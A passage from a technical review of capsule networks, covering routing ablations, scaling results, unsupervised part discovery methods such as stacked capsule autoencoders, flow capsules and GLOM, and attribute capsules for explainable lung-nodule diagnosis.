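Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to extra capacity, since weighting the votes lets the network fit more complicated patterns. Accuracy on the training images rose by a similar amount, from 90.3% to 94.0%, which supports this explanation. The separate matrices mattered even more, since sharing them reduced accuracy to 86.4%. But a convolutional network with large filters and fully connected layers outperformed the capsule network, reaching 97.1% against 95.2%.

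On CIFAR-10, dynamic routing beat uniform routing in 19 of the 21 networks in Mitterreiter and colleagues' table and tied in the other two, although they write that uniform routing was more accurate on both of their datasets. Most of the leads were between 1 and 3 points. The table lists the networks that did best with dynamic routing, and this favourable selection could explain some of the small leads. In three networks with three or four routing steps, uniform routing reached only 13% to 21% accuracy, so training had probably failed. Dynamic routing may help some deep networks to train, even if it doesn't help them to find parts.

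Accuracy on ordinary images can also miss an effect of routing, such as the greater sensitivity to rearranged faces that Venkataraman and colleagues found.

Several later papers report gains from new routing methods. *STAR-CAPS* (Ahmed and Torresani, 2019) replaced the routing loop with attention and an on/off switch on each link between capsules. Its network reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.1% for EM routing. On smallNORB, the photographs of toys, the larger versions of the two networks tied at 98.2%. *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (Heinsen, 2019) reported 99.1% on smallNORB with another algorithm. *OrthCaps* (2024) replaced dynamic routing with a sparse form of attention, and its smaller version has 1.25% as many parameters as the 2017 network.

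In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) route capsules from three image scales together and keep the combinations that agree best. In a small version of the network, replacing this method with dynamic routing lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.7% to 87.5%. The replacement also changed how the network combined the scales, as *MSPCaps* explains, so the drop in accuracy is not due to the routing rule alone.

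These results show that some routing methods work better than others. To show that routing itself helps, researchers would also need to compare each network with a version that uses equal coefficients and is trained just as carefully.

### How far have capsule networks scaled?

The most frequently cited capsule result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, is the 60.07% accuracy that Ahmed and Torresani reported in 2019. Their network had four capsule layers after a convolution and one block of a standard convolutional design. The correct class was among its five best guesses 85.66% of the time. Mitterreiter and colleagues still called the 60.07% the best capsule result in 2023, when other networks had reached about 90%.

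The routing loop accounts for only part of the computation and memory a capsule network needs. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the 2017 front end would produce about 346,000 primary capsules. With a separate matrix of 128 numbers for each pairing of a primary capsule with one of 1,000 classes, the routing layer would have about 44 billion weights, compared with 1.5 million for MNIST. Fixing the coefficients would reduce computation but keep all these weights. Sharing matrices, as *STAR-CAPS* does among the parents of each lower capsule, reduces the number of weights.

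A network that uses routing only at the end has reached much higher accuracy. Heinsen (2022), in *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences*, reached 86.7% on ImageNet by adding three routing layers to BEiT-large, a transformer that others had already trained on images. Heinsen kept the transformer's weights fixed and routed the vectors from all its layers to the 1,000 classes. The result shows that routing can handle long lists of vectors, but much of the accuracy must come from the transformer, and Heinsen gives no result for a simpler final layer on the same vectors.

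Recent capsule work mostly uses smaller tasks. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (2024) tested capsule networks on larger photographs from Imagenette and Imagewoof, which each contain ten ImageNet classes. Training the network first to fill in hidden parts of images improved on the paper's own baseline by 9% on Imagenette. The largest network in *MSPCaps* (March 2026) has 10.9 million parameters.

Researchers now pursue one of the aims of capsules at full scale with other designs. *REViT* (2026) is a transformer whose features change predictably when the image is rotated or mirrored. It reached 79.27% accuracy on ImageNet with 18 million parameters and no pretraining on other data. An ordinary transformer of similar size, trained on rotated and flipped images, reached 72.08%.

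### Where do readable dimensions come from?

Readable drawings in perturbation analysis don't depend on routing either. Gu and Tresp's network without routing produced the same kinds of drawings as a network with routing, and it redrew the digits more accurately.

Gu and colleagues then used four networks to find which components were responsible. The first was a convolutional network whose decoder received all 160 numbers from its last hidden layer. The second divided these numbers into ten groups of 16 and gave the decoder only the group for the correct class, as the 2017 design does. The third added squashing, and the fourth was the full capsule network with routing.

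Changing a single number hardly affected the drawing in the first network. It visibly changed the digits in the second and changed them more strongly in the third. So a convolutional network can produce such drawings if its decoder receives only the correct class's numbers. The third network is less ordinary, since Gu and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a capsule network without routing.

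Changes of up to 0.2 were enough to alter the capsule network's drawings, but the convolutional networks' drawings barely changed until the researchers widened the range of changes to between −8 and 8. Without squashing, a vector's length can exceed 1, so a change of 0.2 may be tiny compared with the vector's values.

They also measured how many dimensions respond to each property, instead of relying only on the drawings. For each digit, they made a series of copies that differed in one way, such as rotation, and computed the variance of each of the 16 numbers across the copies. With $p_d$ for dimension $d$'s share of the total variance, the compactness score is

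$$K = \sum_{d=1}^{16} p_d \log(16\,p_d).$$

The score is 0 if all 16 dimensions vary equally and 2.77 (ln 16) if only one varies. The table gives the average scores on MNIST.

| Change to the digit | Decoder receives all classes | Decoder receives correct class | With squashing as well | With routing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
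| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

Routing lowered the score for every property, but even the best score, 0.3192, is far from 2.77. That best score corresponds to one dimension having about 33% of the variance and the other fifteen sharing the rest equally. The full capsule network's score for rotation corresponds to one dimension having about 8%, compared with an equal share of 6.25%. So in that network, rotating a digit changed all 16 dimensions by similar amounts, which agrees with Tawalbeh and Oramas's finding that they are not disentangled.

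A high score would not guarantee an interpretable dimension. If the same dimension varied most under rotation, scaling and shifting, all three scores would be high, but the dimension would have no single meaning. The score also doesn't measure whether the same dimension responds in every image.

### Unnecessary does not mean unfaithful

A network trained with equal coefficients has different matrices from one trained with routing. Its success shows that the task can be done without routing, but a network trained with routing may still use it. Most of these ablations retrained the network, so they cannot show whether the coefficients in the original network explain its answers.

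In one experiment, Paik and colleagues trained networks with three passes of routing and then switched to equal coefficients only for the test. On smallNORB, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.4% with dynamic routing and from 91.2% to 91.6% with EM routing, so these networks did not need the coefficients computed by routing to maintain their accuracy. Individual answers may still have changed. The two versions of the dynamic-routing network could disagree on up to about 17.5% of the test set, if they made errors on entirely different images.

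In another experiment, Paik and colleagues compared two ways of guessing the digit in an MNIST image. One picked the class with the largest activation before routing, and the other picked the class with the largest total of coefficients after it. Both were right on 95.75% of images, and exactly one was right on 1.75%. Routing therefore usually gives the largest total to the class that the votes already favored, and an explanation that cites the coefficients as the reason for the answer may reverse cause and effect. Neither guess is the network's output, so the experiment does not measure how many answers routing changed.

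A capsule network without routing has no parse tree, but if the votes decide its answer, they can still explain it. The contribution formula from the section on routing coefficients also works when every coefficient is 0.1. The last layer is then simpler to explain, because removing one capsule doesn't change the weights of the others and so has no indirect effects through routing like the one A had through B.

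To find out whether coefficients matter in a network that uses them, researchers can change them one image at a time. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) does something similar in a transformer that uses learned weights to combine information from several internal sources. It sets the weights $\alpha_s$ of chosen sources to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\,\alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\,\alpha_{s'}},$$

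where $m_s$ is 0 for a removed source and 1 for the others. As a control, the researchers also use a model whose routing weights do not depend on the input.

In a capsule network, the same operation would cut the link between a lower capsule and one parent. Rescaling would then move that link's weight to the other classes, so a fall in the winning class's lead could come from the lost link or from the weight the other classes gained. A cleaner test would keep the votes fixed and replace the routing coefficients with those from another image of the same digit. If the class capsules' lengths stayed the same, the network's classification would not depend on the coefficients that routing computed for that particular image.

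## Can capsule networks discover parts without labels?

Capsule networks trained on class labels have not developed a convincing hierarchy of parts, and their training objective does little to encourage one. The margin loss depends only on the lengths of the class capsules, so any set of middle capsules that produces the right lengths satisfies it equally well, whether or not one of them represents a loop and another a stroke.

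Suppose two middle capsules do represent a loop and a stroke, with poses $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$, and send votes to a parent with equal routing coefficients. Apart from a constant factor, the parent's input is $\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{u}_2$. Now replace both capsules with mixtures and adjust the matrices to match:

$$\mathbf{u}'_{1,2}=\frac{\mathbf{u}_1\pm\mathbf{u}_2}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad \mathbf{W}'_{1,2}=\frac{\mathbf{W}_1\pm\mathbf{W}_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

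When multiplied out, $\mathbf{W}'_1\mathbf{u}'_1+\mathbf{W}'_2\mathbf{u}'_2$ equals the original sum, so the parent receives the same input even though each capsule now responds to both loops and strokes. Squashing and unequal coefficients mean the two versions are not exactly equivalent, but nothing in the loss favours the readable one.

Researchers can supply the missing pressure with labels for named attributes, or they can look for a training task in which parts are useful.

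### Capsules without the class mask

The class capsules of the 2017 network specialise partly because nine of the ten are set to zero during training before the decoder redraws the digit. *Sparse Unsupervised Capsules Generalize Better* (Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo, 2018) removed this masking and the margin loss, so the network was trained only to redraw its input.

The network still redrew digits well, but its capsules no longer specialised. Every capsule contributed a little to every drawing, and leaving any one out made hardly any difference. Changing a number in a pose vector produced small edits scattered around the digit. Averaged over 10,000 images, the routing coefficients were similar for all the top capsules, so they no longer formed a parse tree.

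Rawlinson and colleagues inferred that the middle layers of a deep capsule network would fail in the same way even with class labels, because the mask applies only at the top, but they did not train deeper networks to check. Mitterreiter and colleagues later trained such networks and found that many middle capsules became inactive. This is a different failure, but it leaves the parse tree just as unreadable.

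To restore specialisation, Rawlinson and colleagues let only a few capsules contribute to each drawing. Their network has 16 top capsules with no assigned meanings. For each one, they take the largest routing coefficient it receives at each of the 36 positions in the primary-capsule grid and add these up. They then rank the capsules by this total, from $r_j=0$ for the highest to 15 for the lowest, and multiply each capsule's output by

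$$m_j=e^{-12\,r_j/15}.$$

The top-ranked capsule keeps its full output, the second keeps 45% and the third 20%. Weights below 0.01 become zero, so every capsule ranked seventh or lower outputs zero. At first the same few capsules ranked highest on every image, so the researchers added a boost for capsules that ranked first on fewer than 4% of images and reduced it for those that ranked first on more than 10%.

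With these changes, different capsules responded to different digits again. Changing one number in the leading capsule altered the stroke thickness or slant, opened or closed a loop, or turned a 3 into a 5. But because one capsule produces most of the reconstructed image, it has to encode most of the digit. The method therefore favours capsules for common digit shapes, some shared between classes, over capsules for single strokes. Rawlinson and colleagues displayed these shapes but did not compare them with labelled parts.

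They also trained a separate classifier on the capsules' outputs. It reached 90.1% accuracy on affNIST's distorted digits with the sparsity rule and 60.6% without it. This classifier had learned from labelled affNIST digits, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with the 2017 network's 79%. When it learned only from ordinary digits, it reached 17.0% on affNIST.

Capsules may not always need such a rule to specialise without labels. *3D Point Capsule Networks* (2018) describes capsules trained to reconstruct three-dimensional shapes made of points. The published picture shows ten randomly chosen capsules, each concentrating on a local region. When the researchers replaced dynamic routing with a simple layer, the capsules spread over the whole shape and the reconstruction got worse. The evidence for the local regions is visual, and they sometimes differed from the parts that people mark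 on such shapes.

### Objects that predict their parts

In the networks described so far, parts vote for the object. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reverses this, so that the object predicts the poses of its parts.

The first stage of their model splits an image into parts. For MNIST, it has 24 part capsules, each with a learned 11-by-11-pixel template that stays the same for every image. For each part $m$, an encoder computes a presence probability $d_m$ and six numbers that specify how to rotate, shift, scale and shear the template. The decoder applies these transformations and overlays the templates to reconstruct the image. The six numbers have known meanings because the decoder uses them to transform the templates geometrically, whereas the 2017 network's decoder can use a pose number in any way that helps reconstruct the image.

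Training maximises the likelihood of the image, which is a product over pixels. For a pixel $(i,j)$ with brightness $y_{ij}$, the model adds up one Gaussian for each template:

$$p(\mathbf{y})=\prod_{i,j}\sum_m \pi_{m,ij}\;\mathcal{N}\big(y_{ij}\,\big|\,\hat{y}_{m,ij},\,\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}_{m,ij}$ is the brightness that the transformed template gives the pixel. The weight $\pi_{m,ij}$ is proportional to the part's presence times the template's opacity at that pixel.

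The second stage groups the parts into objects. A SetTransformer reads all the parts and produces a set of object capsules. Object capsule $k$ has a presence probability $a_k$ and a matrix $\mathbf{O}_k$ for the object's position relative to the viewer. For each part it also computes a matrix $\mathbf{P}_{k,m}$, which gives the part's place within the object, and a probability $a_{k,m}$ that the object includes the part. The predicted pose of the part is

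$$\mathbf{V}_{k,m}=\mathbf{O}_k\,\mathbf{P}_{k,m}.$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the poses $\mathbf{x}_m$ that the first stage found:

$$p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{d})=\prod_m\Big[\sum_k \rho_{k,m}\;\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{x}_m\,\big|\,\mathbf{V}_{k,m},\,\lambda_{k,m}\big)\Big]^{d_m},$$

where $\lambda_{k,m}$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and the weight $\rho_{k,m}$ is proportional to the product of $a_k$ and $a_{k,m}$. If a part is absent, $d_m$ is 0, its factor becomes 1, and it has no effect.

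This formula also assigns parts to objects, without a routing loop. Suppose a stroke has a horizontal position of 2.0, and two equally weighted object capsules predict 2.1 and 4.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two densities are in the ratio $e^{-0.02}$ to $e^{-8}$, so the first object gets more than 99.9% of the responsibility for the stroke.

Kosiorek and colleagues tested the grouping stage on point patterns whose correct grouping was known. They generated up to 11 points from two squares and a triangle, each scaled, rotated and shifted at random, and gave the model the points directly instead of an image. The model assigned fewer than 4% of the points to the wrong shape. A baseline that predicted the points without separating an object's position from its geometry got 26% wrong.

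### What the stroke templates show

For images, Kosiorek and colleagues tested whether the object capsules corresponded to classes. They grouped the vectors of presence probabilities into ten clusters and matched these to the ten classes, using the matching that gave the highest accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of other methods that train without labels, including IIC, which trains a network to assign two altered copies of an image to the same cluster.

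| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering the pixels | 53.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 81.2% | – | 31.4% |
| IIC | 98.4% | – | 57.6% |
| Stacked capsules, clusters | 98.7% | 55.3% | 25.0% |
| Stacked capsules, linear classifier trained with labels | 99.0% | 67.3% | 33.5% |

The MNIST result depends on a penalty that controls how many capsules the model uses. Without extra constraints, the model tended to use all its capsules for every image, or the same few regardless of the image. The penalty, added by Kosiorek and colleagues, pushes the model towards using $K/C$ object capsules per image, where $K$ is the total number of object capsules and $C$ is the number of classes. On MNIST this is 24/10 = 2.4. Training uses no labels, but it does use the number of classes, and it assumes that the classes are equally common and that each image contains one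 object. In separate runs on ordinary MNIST digits, removing the penalty lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 72.4%.

These scores show that object capsules specialise, but not that the parts below them are sensible. *Capsule Networks* (2020), which recasts capsules as a probabilistic model, also uses classification to test whether the higher capsules specialise. It cautions against comparing scores between papers, because Rawlinson and colleagues classified vectors that combine presence with pose, which is a less strict test than using presence alone.

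The evidence about the parts themselves consists of pictures of the learned templates. On MNIST, the templates look like strokes. On SVHN, they often look like double strokes, because Kosiorek and colleagues had the model reconstruct only the edges of each photograph, and a thick stroke has two edges. Neither dataset has labelled strokes to compare the templates with. On CIFAR-10, the method fails even at classification, doing worse than an ordinary autoencoder. Kosiorek and colleagues attribute this to its inability to model backgrounds and suspect that fixed templates are too simple for real objects.

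### Parts that move together

The templates also failed to capture coherent parts in simpler pictures. Sabour, Tagliasacchi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Part Representation by Flow Capsules*, trained the stacked model on coloured circles, squares and triangles, which it reconstructed approximately. With textured shapes on photographic backgrounds, the templates turned into blobs because the model had to reconstruct the whole image, so it used them for texture and background too.

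Flow Capsules use motion instead, since areas of an image that move together often belong together. An encoder gives each capsule a shape vector, a depth and four pose numbers for horizontal position, vertical position, rotation and scale. A decoder turns the shape vector into a mask that marks the pixels the part covers. Where masks overlap, the depths determine which part hides the other.

During training, the encoder processes two successive video frames separately. Let $\mathbf{P}_k$ and $\mathbf{P}'_k$ be the transformations that place part $k$ in the first and second frames. Then $\mathbf{T}_k=\mathbf{P}'_k\mathbf{P}_k^{-1}$ describes how the part moved, and the predicted movement of pixel $u$ is

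$$\Phi(u)=\sum_k \Lambda_k^{+}(u)\,\big[\mathbf{T}_k(u)-u\big],$$

where $\Lambda_k^{+}(u)$ is the extent to which part $k$ is visible at that pixel. The model uses these movements to predict the second frame from the first, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. If a single mask covers both a moving leg and a still torso, one of them gets the wrong movement and the error rises. Two parts that always move together, however, give the model no reason to separate them.

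After training, the encoder needs only one still image. Sabour and colleagues used intersection over union to compare its masks with labelled ones. The other two methods in the table also learn from motion, and PSD also received the true movements as input during training.

| Method | Geometric shapes | Torso | Left leg | Right leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Capsules | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
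| PSD | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| R-NEM | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

This is much better evidence than a display of templates. On textured shapes with photographic backgrounds, the score was still 0.89. Removing the depths lowered the score on plain shapes from 0.96 to 0.54. In videos of people exercising, the same capsule tended to mark the same body part in every picture. But the body-part scores average only 0.58 and come from just 30 test images. Sabour and colleagues displayed the masks for heads without scoring them.

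They also used Flow Capsules as the first stage of the stacked model. With four clusters, this raised classification accuracy from 48% to 79% on the plain shapes, but only from 49% to 52% on the textured ones. With 100 clusters, each labelled with its most common class, accuracy rose from 59% to 99% on the plain shapes and from 51% to 74% on the textured ones. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* presents the same comparison and notes that the representations of the plain shapes formed only 28 clusters even when the researchers allowed 100.

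Each geometric shape is a whole object, so this experiment hardly tests whether capsules can combine several parts. For the exercise videos, Sabour and colleagues did not test whether a higher capsule joined the legs and torso into a person. The segmentation scores therefore support the claim that capsules can find parts, but they don't measure whether higher capsules combine those parts into objects.

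### GLOM's islands of similar vectors

Most capsule networks reserve a capsule for each kind of part. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, called this their fundamental weakness because it forces a decision about whether, for example, an eye and a car headlight are the same kind of part. A capsule shared by both cannot predict whether the whole is a face or a car, but with separate capsules the network cannot represent the similarity between how an eye fits into a face and how a headlight fits into a car.

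Hinton's alternative, GLOM, has neither dedicated capsules nor routing. It was a proposal, not a working system, as Hinton says at the start of the paper. Every small patch of the image gets a column of vectors, one for each of about five levels. A column over a nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. Other patches of the same nose should settle on the same nose vector, and Hinton calls a group of matching vectors an island.

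Each island is a node of the parse tree. Suppose two patches cover a nose and two cover a mouth. Their vectors would be $n, n, m, m$ at the part level and $f, f, f, f$ at the object level. The islands $n$ and $m$ both lie within $f$, so the nose and mouth belong to the same face.

To form islands, GLOM updates each vector repeatedly with a weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, the vector's previous value, and an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. For the last of these, location $x$ gives location $y$ the weight

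$$w_{xy}=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{L}_x\cdot\mathbf{L}_y}}{\sum_z e^{\beta\,\mathbf{L}_x\cdot\mathbf{L}_z}},$$

where $\mathbf{L}_x$ is the vector at $x$ and $\beta$ controls how selective the average is. With vectors of length 1 and $\beta=5$, an identical neighbour gets $e^5$, or about 148 times, the weight of one at right angles. Similar vectors therefore draw closer together, while dissimilar ones have little effect on each other.

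EM routing looks for clusters among votes that stay fixed. This is a problem for an ambiguous part such as a circle, which could be a left or a right eye and so cannot cast one correct vote for the position of the face. In GLOM, the circle's prediction can start out vague and become sharper as the neighbouring patches settle.

Hinton suggested training GLOM without labels to fill in missing regions of images, with an extra reward for agreement between the predictions and the updated vectors. Agreement is easiest if all the vectors become the same, a failure called collapse, which would leave one large island and no tree. Hinton thought the danger might be smaller in GLOM than in other methods because each location can match only selected neighbours.

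Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a highly simplified version of GLOM in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*. It formed islands covering all the locations of the same object and tolerated strong noise in the input, but its training was supervised.

### Do the islands match real parts?

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) turned GLOM into an image classifier called Agglomerator, which also relies on labels. The first stage of training makes the representations of images from the same class more similar and those from different classes less similar. The second stage freezes the learned weights and trains a classifier on top. Agglomerator can therefore show that islands form, but not that a network discovers them without labels.

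It handled many classes better than earlier capsule networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, its error was 41.0%, compared with 82.0% for the 2017 design, though it also had more parameters (72 million, compared with 6.8 million). On CIFAR-10, its error was 11.2%, slightly worse than the 2017 design's 10.6%.

For a few images, Garau and colleagues reduced each patch's vector to two dimensions and drew it as an arrow. Neighbouring arrows differ at the lowest level, form small groups at the middle levels, and form two islands at the top, one for the object and one for the background. They did not compare the outlines of these groups with labelled parts. Smooth groups could appear even if none matched a part such as an ear or a wheel, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike and the attention step averages similar vectors.

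Garau and colleagues consider attention essential to the islands, but after 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the error was 12.8% with attention and 12.7% without it. If the islands do depend on attention, the classifier seems not to need them, much as many capsule networks do not need dynamic routing.

CCNet, a later GLOM network, gets its hierarchy from Segment Anything, a model trained on more than a billion segmentation masks. For each patch, Segment Anything supplies one mask for the whole object, one for a part and one for a smaller part, and a pretrained encoder turns these into CCNet's initial vectors. In *FEDPARTWHOLE*, Radwan and Shehata (2024) trained CCNet with class labels on three of four styles of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the fourth. Its average accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 34.8% for Agglomerator. The islands that the paper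 displays come from step zero, before CCNet's first update, so they show the hierarchy that Segment Anything supplied rather than one that CCNet discovered. Radwan and Shehata did not score these islands against labelled parts.

The most recent attempt, *Modern GLOM*, is a preprint by Rajat Modi and Yogesh Rawat from October 2026. They report that their earlier GLOM system collapsed when it had to represent several levels. That system learned by imitating a large pretrained vision network, and they had wrongly assumed that the inner layers of such networks already contained a part-whole hierarchy.

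Modi and Rawat's new design represents the link between a part and its whole as a constant angle between two vectors. An angle of zero would mean the vectors had collapsed into one. In a small demonstration, three part vectors that started out identical to the whole's vector moved to right angles with it in about 60 steps. This is weak evidence about real images, because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Modi and Rawat raise this objection themselves and reply that a network could learn other angles. They show a five-level hierarchy for a face but leave quantitative results to a later paper.

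## Can capsules be given meanings in advance?

When capsules are trained without labels, people have to interpret them afterwards and may disagree about what they represent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a meaning for each capsule in advance and training it on matching labels. Other designs don't assign meanings in advance but make the explanation part of the network's calculation.

### Capsules for radiologists' criteria

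When radiologists judge whether a nodule, a small lump in the lung, is likely to be cancer, they consider features such as its roundness and whether spikes radiate from its edge. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) describes X-Caps, a network that gives each of six such features its own capsule of 16 numbers. The features are subtlety (how easy the nodule is to see), sphericity, margin sharpness, lobulation (a lobed outline), spiculation (spikes) and texture.

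The training data came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Up to four radiologists rated each nodule's features and its likelihood of being malignant, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. LaLonde and colleagues excluded nodules with an average malignancy rating of 3, leaving 646 benign and 503 malignant ones. Accuracy on this dataset therefore measures agreement with radiologists' ratings rather than with biopsy results.

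A nodule can be both round and spiculated, so its attributes should not compete for votes as digits do. X-Caps therefore replaces the softmax in dynamic routing with

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{e^{b_{ij}}+1},$$

which lets a lower capsule give a high coefficient to several parents at once. With the original softmax, accuracy on malignancy fell from 86.4% to 80.7%.

The length of each attribute capsule's vector $\mathbf{v}_a$ gives the attribute's score, and training pushes it towards the radiologists' average rating. A final layer calculates the diagnosis from the 6 × 16 = 96 numbers in these capsules and nothing else. For each malignancy rating $m$ from 1 to 5, it computes

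$$z_m = \beta_m + \sum_a \mathbf{w}_{m,a}\cdot\mathbf{v}_a,$$

where $\beta_m$ and $\mathbf{w}_{m,a}$ are learned weights. A softmax turns the five results into probabilities, and training compares them with a bell curve fitted to the radiologists' ratings. If the radiologists disagreed about a nodule, the network should spread its probabilities too.

LaLonde and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one point of the radiologists' rating. X-Caps predicted texture correctly for 93.1% of nodules and lobulation for 70.7%. It predicted malignancy correctly for 86.4%, compared with 77.0% for a network of the 2017 type without attribute capsules. The measure is lenient, since a network that always predicted 3 would be correct for every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4.

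### Adding example images

A predicted attribute score may be wrong, and readers cannot check it from the number alone. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, addressed this with Proto-Caps, which illustrates each score with an image from the training set. It has eight attribute capsules, and the two new ones are calcification and internal structure.

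For each possible rating of each attribute, Proto-Caps learns several prototypes, which are vectors of the same size as the capsule's. Training moves the capsule's vector closer to a prototype with the correct rating by reducing

$$L_{\text{clu}} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_a \min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_a}\lVert\mathbf{v}_a-\mathbf{p}\rVert,$$

where $A$ is the number of attributes and $P_a$ is the set of prototypes with the correct rating for attribute $a$. Another term pushes the vector away from prototypes with other ratings. The network links each prototype to the training nodule whose capsule vector is most similar.

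For a new nodule, Proto-Caps finds the prototype closest to each capsule's vector, reports that prototype's rating and displays its image. It then calculates the diagnosis from the eight chosen prototypes instead of the original vectors. If the nodule has a smooth edge but the prototype shown for spiculation is covered in spikes, the reader has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025) reported 93.1% accuracy on malignancy and an average of 92.2% on the eight attributes, again counting predictions within one point as correct. A three-dimensional version reached 94.3% and 95.3%. Some attribute scores may be less impressive than they look. Accuracy on internal structure was 99.4%, but always giving the same answer would also score very highly if nearly all nodules had the same rating.

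A stricter measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) used it to test how well they could predict the same eight attributes from the outputs of two large pretrained networks. Of the four attributes they highlight, $R^2$ was close to zero for internal structure, calcification and sphericity, and at most 0.24 for subtlety. These figures don't apply to Proto-Caps, which trains its whole network on the attributes, but $R^2$ could also be used to measure how much its capsules had learned.

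### Do the explanations help radiologists?

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to rate the malignancy of 36 nodules with help from Proto-Caps. The radiologists saw only the network's diagnosis for a third of the nodules, the diagnosis and attribute scores for another third, and the diagnosis, scores and prototype images for the rest. The researchers chose the nodules so that the network was wrong about half of them.

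The radiologists did best with both attribute scores and prototypes when the network was right. When it was wrong, they did worse with both than with the diagnosis alone, while scores without prototypes made little difference. They also tended to be more confident in the network's wrong answers when the explanations were fuller. Still, five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes.

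The study has only 36 judgements for each combination of explanation type and correct or incorrect diagnosis. Each explanation type also came with different nodules, so some of the differences between types may be due to how difficult the nodules were. The radiologists saw a single flat image instead of the full scan and patient history, which may have made them easier to persuade. Gallée et al. now suggest using Proto-Caps mainly in development and testing, and in clinical practice only as a warning when the network's output suggests that a radiologist has missed a cancer.

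### Separating relevant from irrelevant information

Expert labels are expensive. *iCaps* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the network learn its own concepts but restricts what kind of information they can contain. The network describes an image with two vectors. A capsule network based on DeepCaps produces $\mathbf{c}$, which should contain everything relevant to the class, and a separate encoder $E$ produces the residual $\mathbf{r}$, which should contain the rest. For CelebA faces labelled female or male, $\mathbf{c}$ has 8 numbers and $\mathbf{r}$ has 16.

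Training relies on swaps. A generator combines $\mathbf{c}$ from an image of class $i$ with $\mathbf{r}$ from an image of class $j$ to draw a new image, $\hat{x}^{c^i,r^j}$. A classifier $C$ should still assign it to class $i$, and with the same scores as if the residual had not changed. The class-similarity loss penalises any difference:

$$L_{\text{CS}} = \big\lVert C(\hat{x}^{c^i,r^i}) - C(\hat{x}^{c^i,r^j})\big\rVert^2.$$

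A residual-similarity loss compares the residual of an original image with the residual of a generated image that should share it:

$$L_{\text{RS}} = \big\lVert E(x^i) - E(\hat{x}^{c^j,r^i})\big\rVert^2.$$

Another loss makes every number in $\mathbf{c}$ differ between the classes on average. To discourage overlap, the generator draws pairs of images that differ in only one number of $\mathbf{c}$, and another network has to identify which number changed. This would be difficult if two numbers both controlled hair length, but it would still be easy if one number changed both hair length and makeup. The penalty therefore reduces duplication without guaranteeing that each number has a single meaning.

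Jung and colleagues tested the split by training a classifier on $\mathbf{r}$ alone. It was right 9.9% of the time on MNIST and SVHN and 50.1% on CelebA, no better than guessing. With the best of three earlier methods, the classifier was right 16.3% of the time on SVHN and 51.7% on CelebA. The full network was 92.0% accurate on SVHN, compared with 97.1% for DeepCaps, although Jung and colleagues describe its performance as undiminished. On CelebA it was slightly more accurate than DeepCaps.

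Jung and colleagues gave the numbers in iCaps their meanings after training. They looked at faces with high and low values of each number and named the eight concepts age, hair length, makeup, skin tone, men's fringe, clothes, beard and smiling. Some of these reflect biases in the dataset, where about twice as many women as men are labelled "smiling". Finding such biases is useful, but the training may also have strengthened them, because it required the network to find eight differences between women and men even if it needed fewer. Without that requirement, some of the numbers were only weakly related to the class.

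The published examples also allow a more exact explanation than the one Jung and colleagues give. The network's confidence is the length of the class capsule, so each number's contribution is its share of the squared length. For one face that the network confidently classified as female, smiling accounts for 27% of the squared length and hair length for only 7%, though Jung and colleagues mention long hair first. Squaring removes the sign of each number, so the sign has no direct effect on the confidence. The value for "beard" is 0.408, meaning no beard, but changing it to −0.408, which would mean a beard, would leave the confidence in "female" the same.

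### Replacing routing with attention

*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* takes a different approach, making the step that combines the capsules serve as the explanation. Gu's design, GraCapsNets, treats all the primary capsules of one type as a graph, with one node for each position in the image. Positions $i$ and $j$ have a connection of strength

$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

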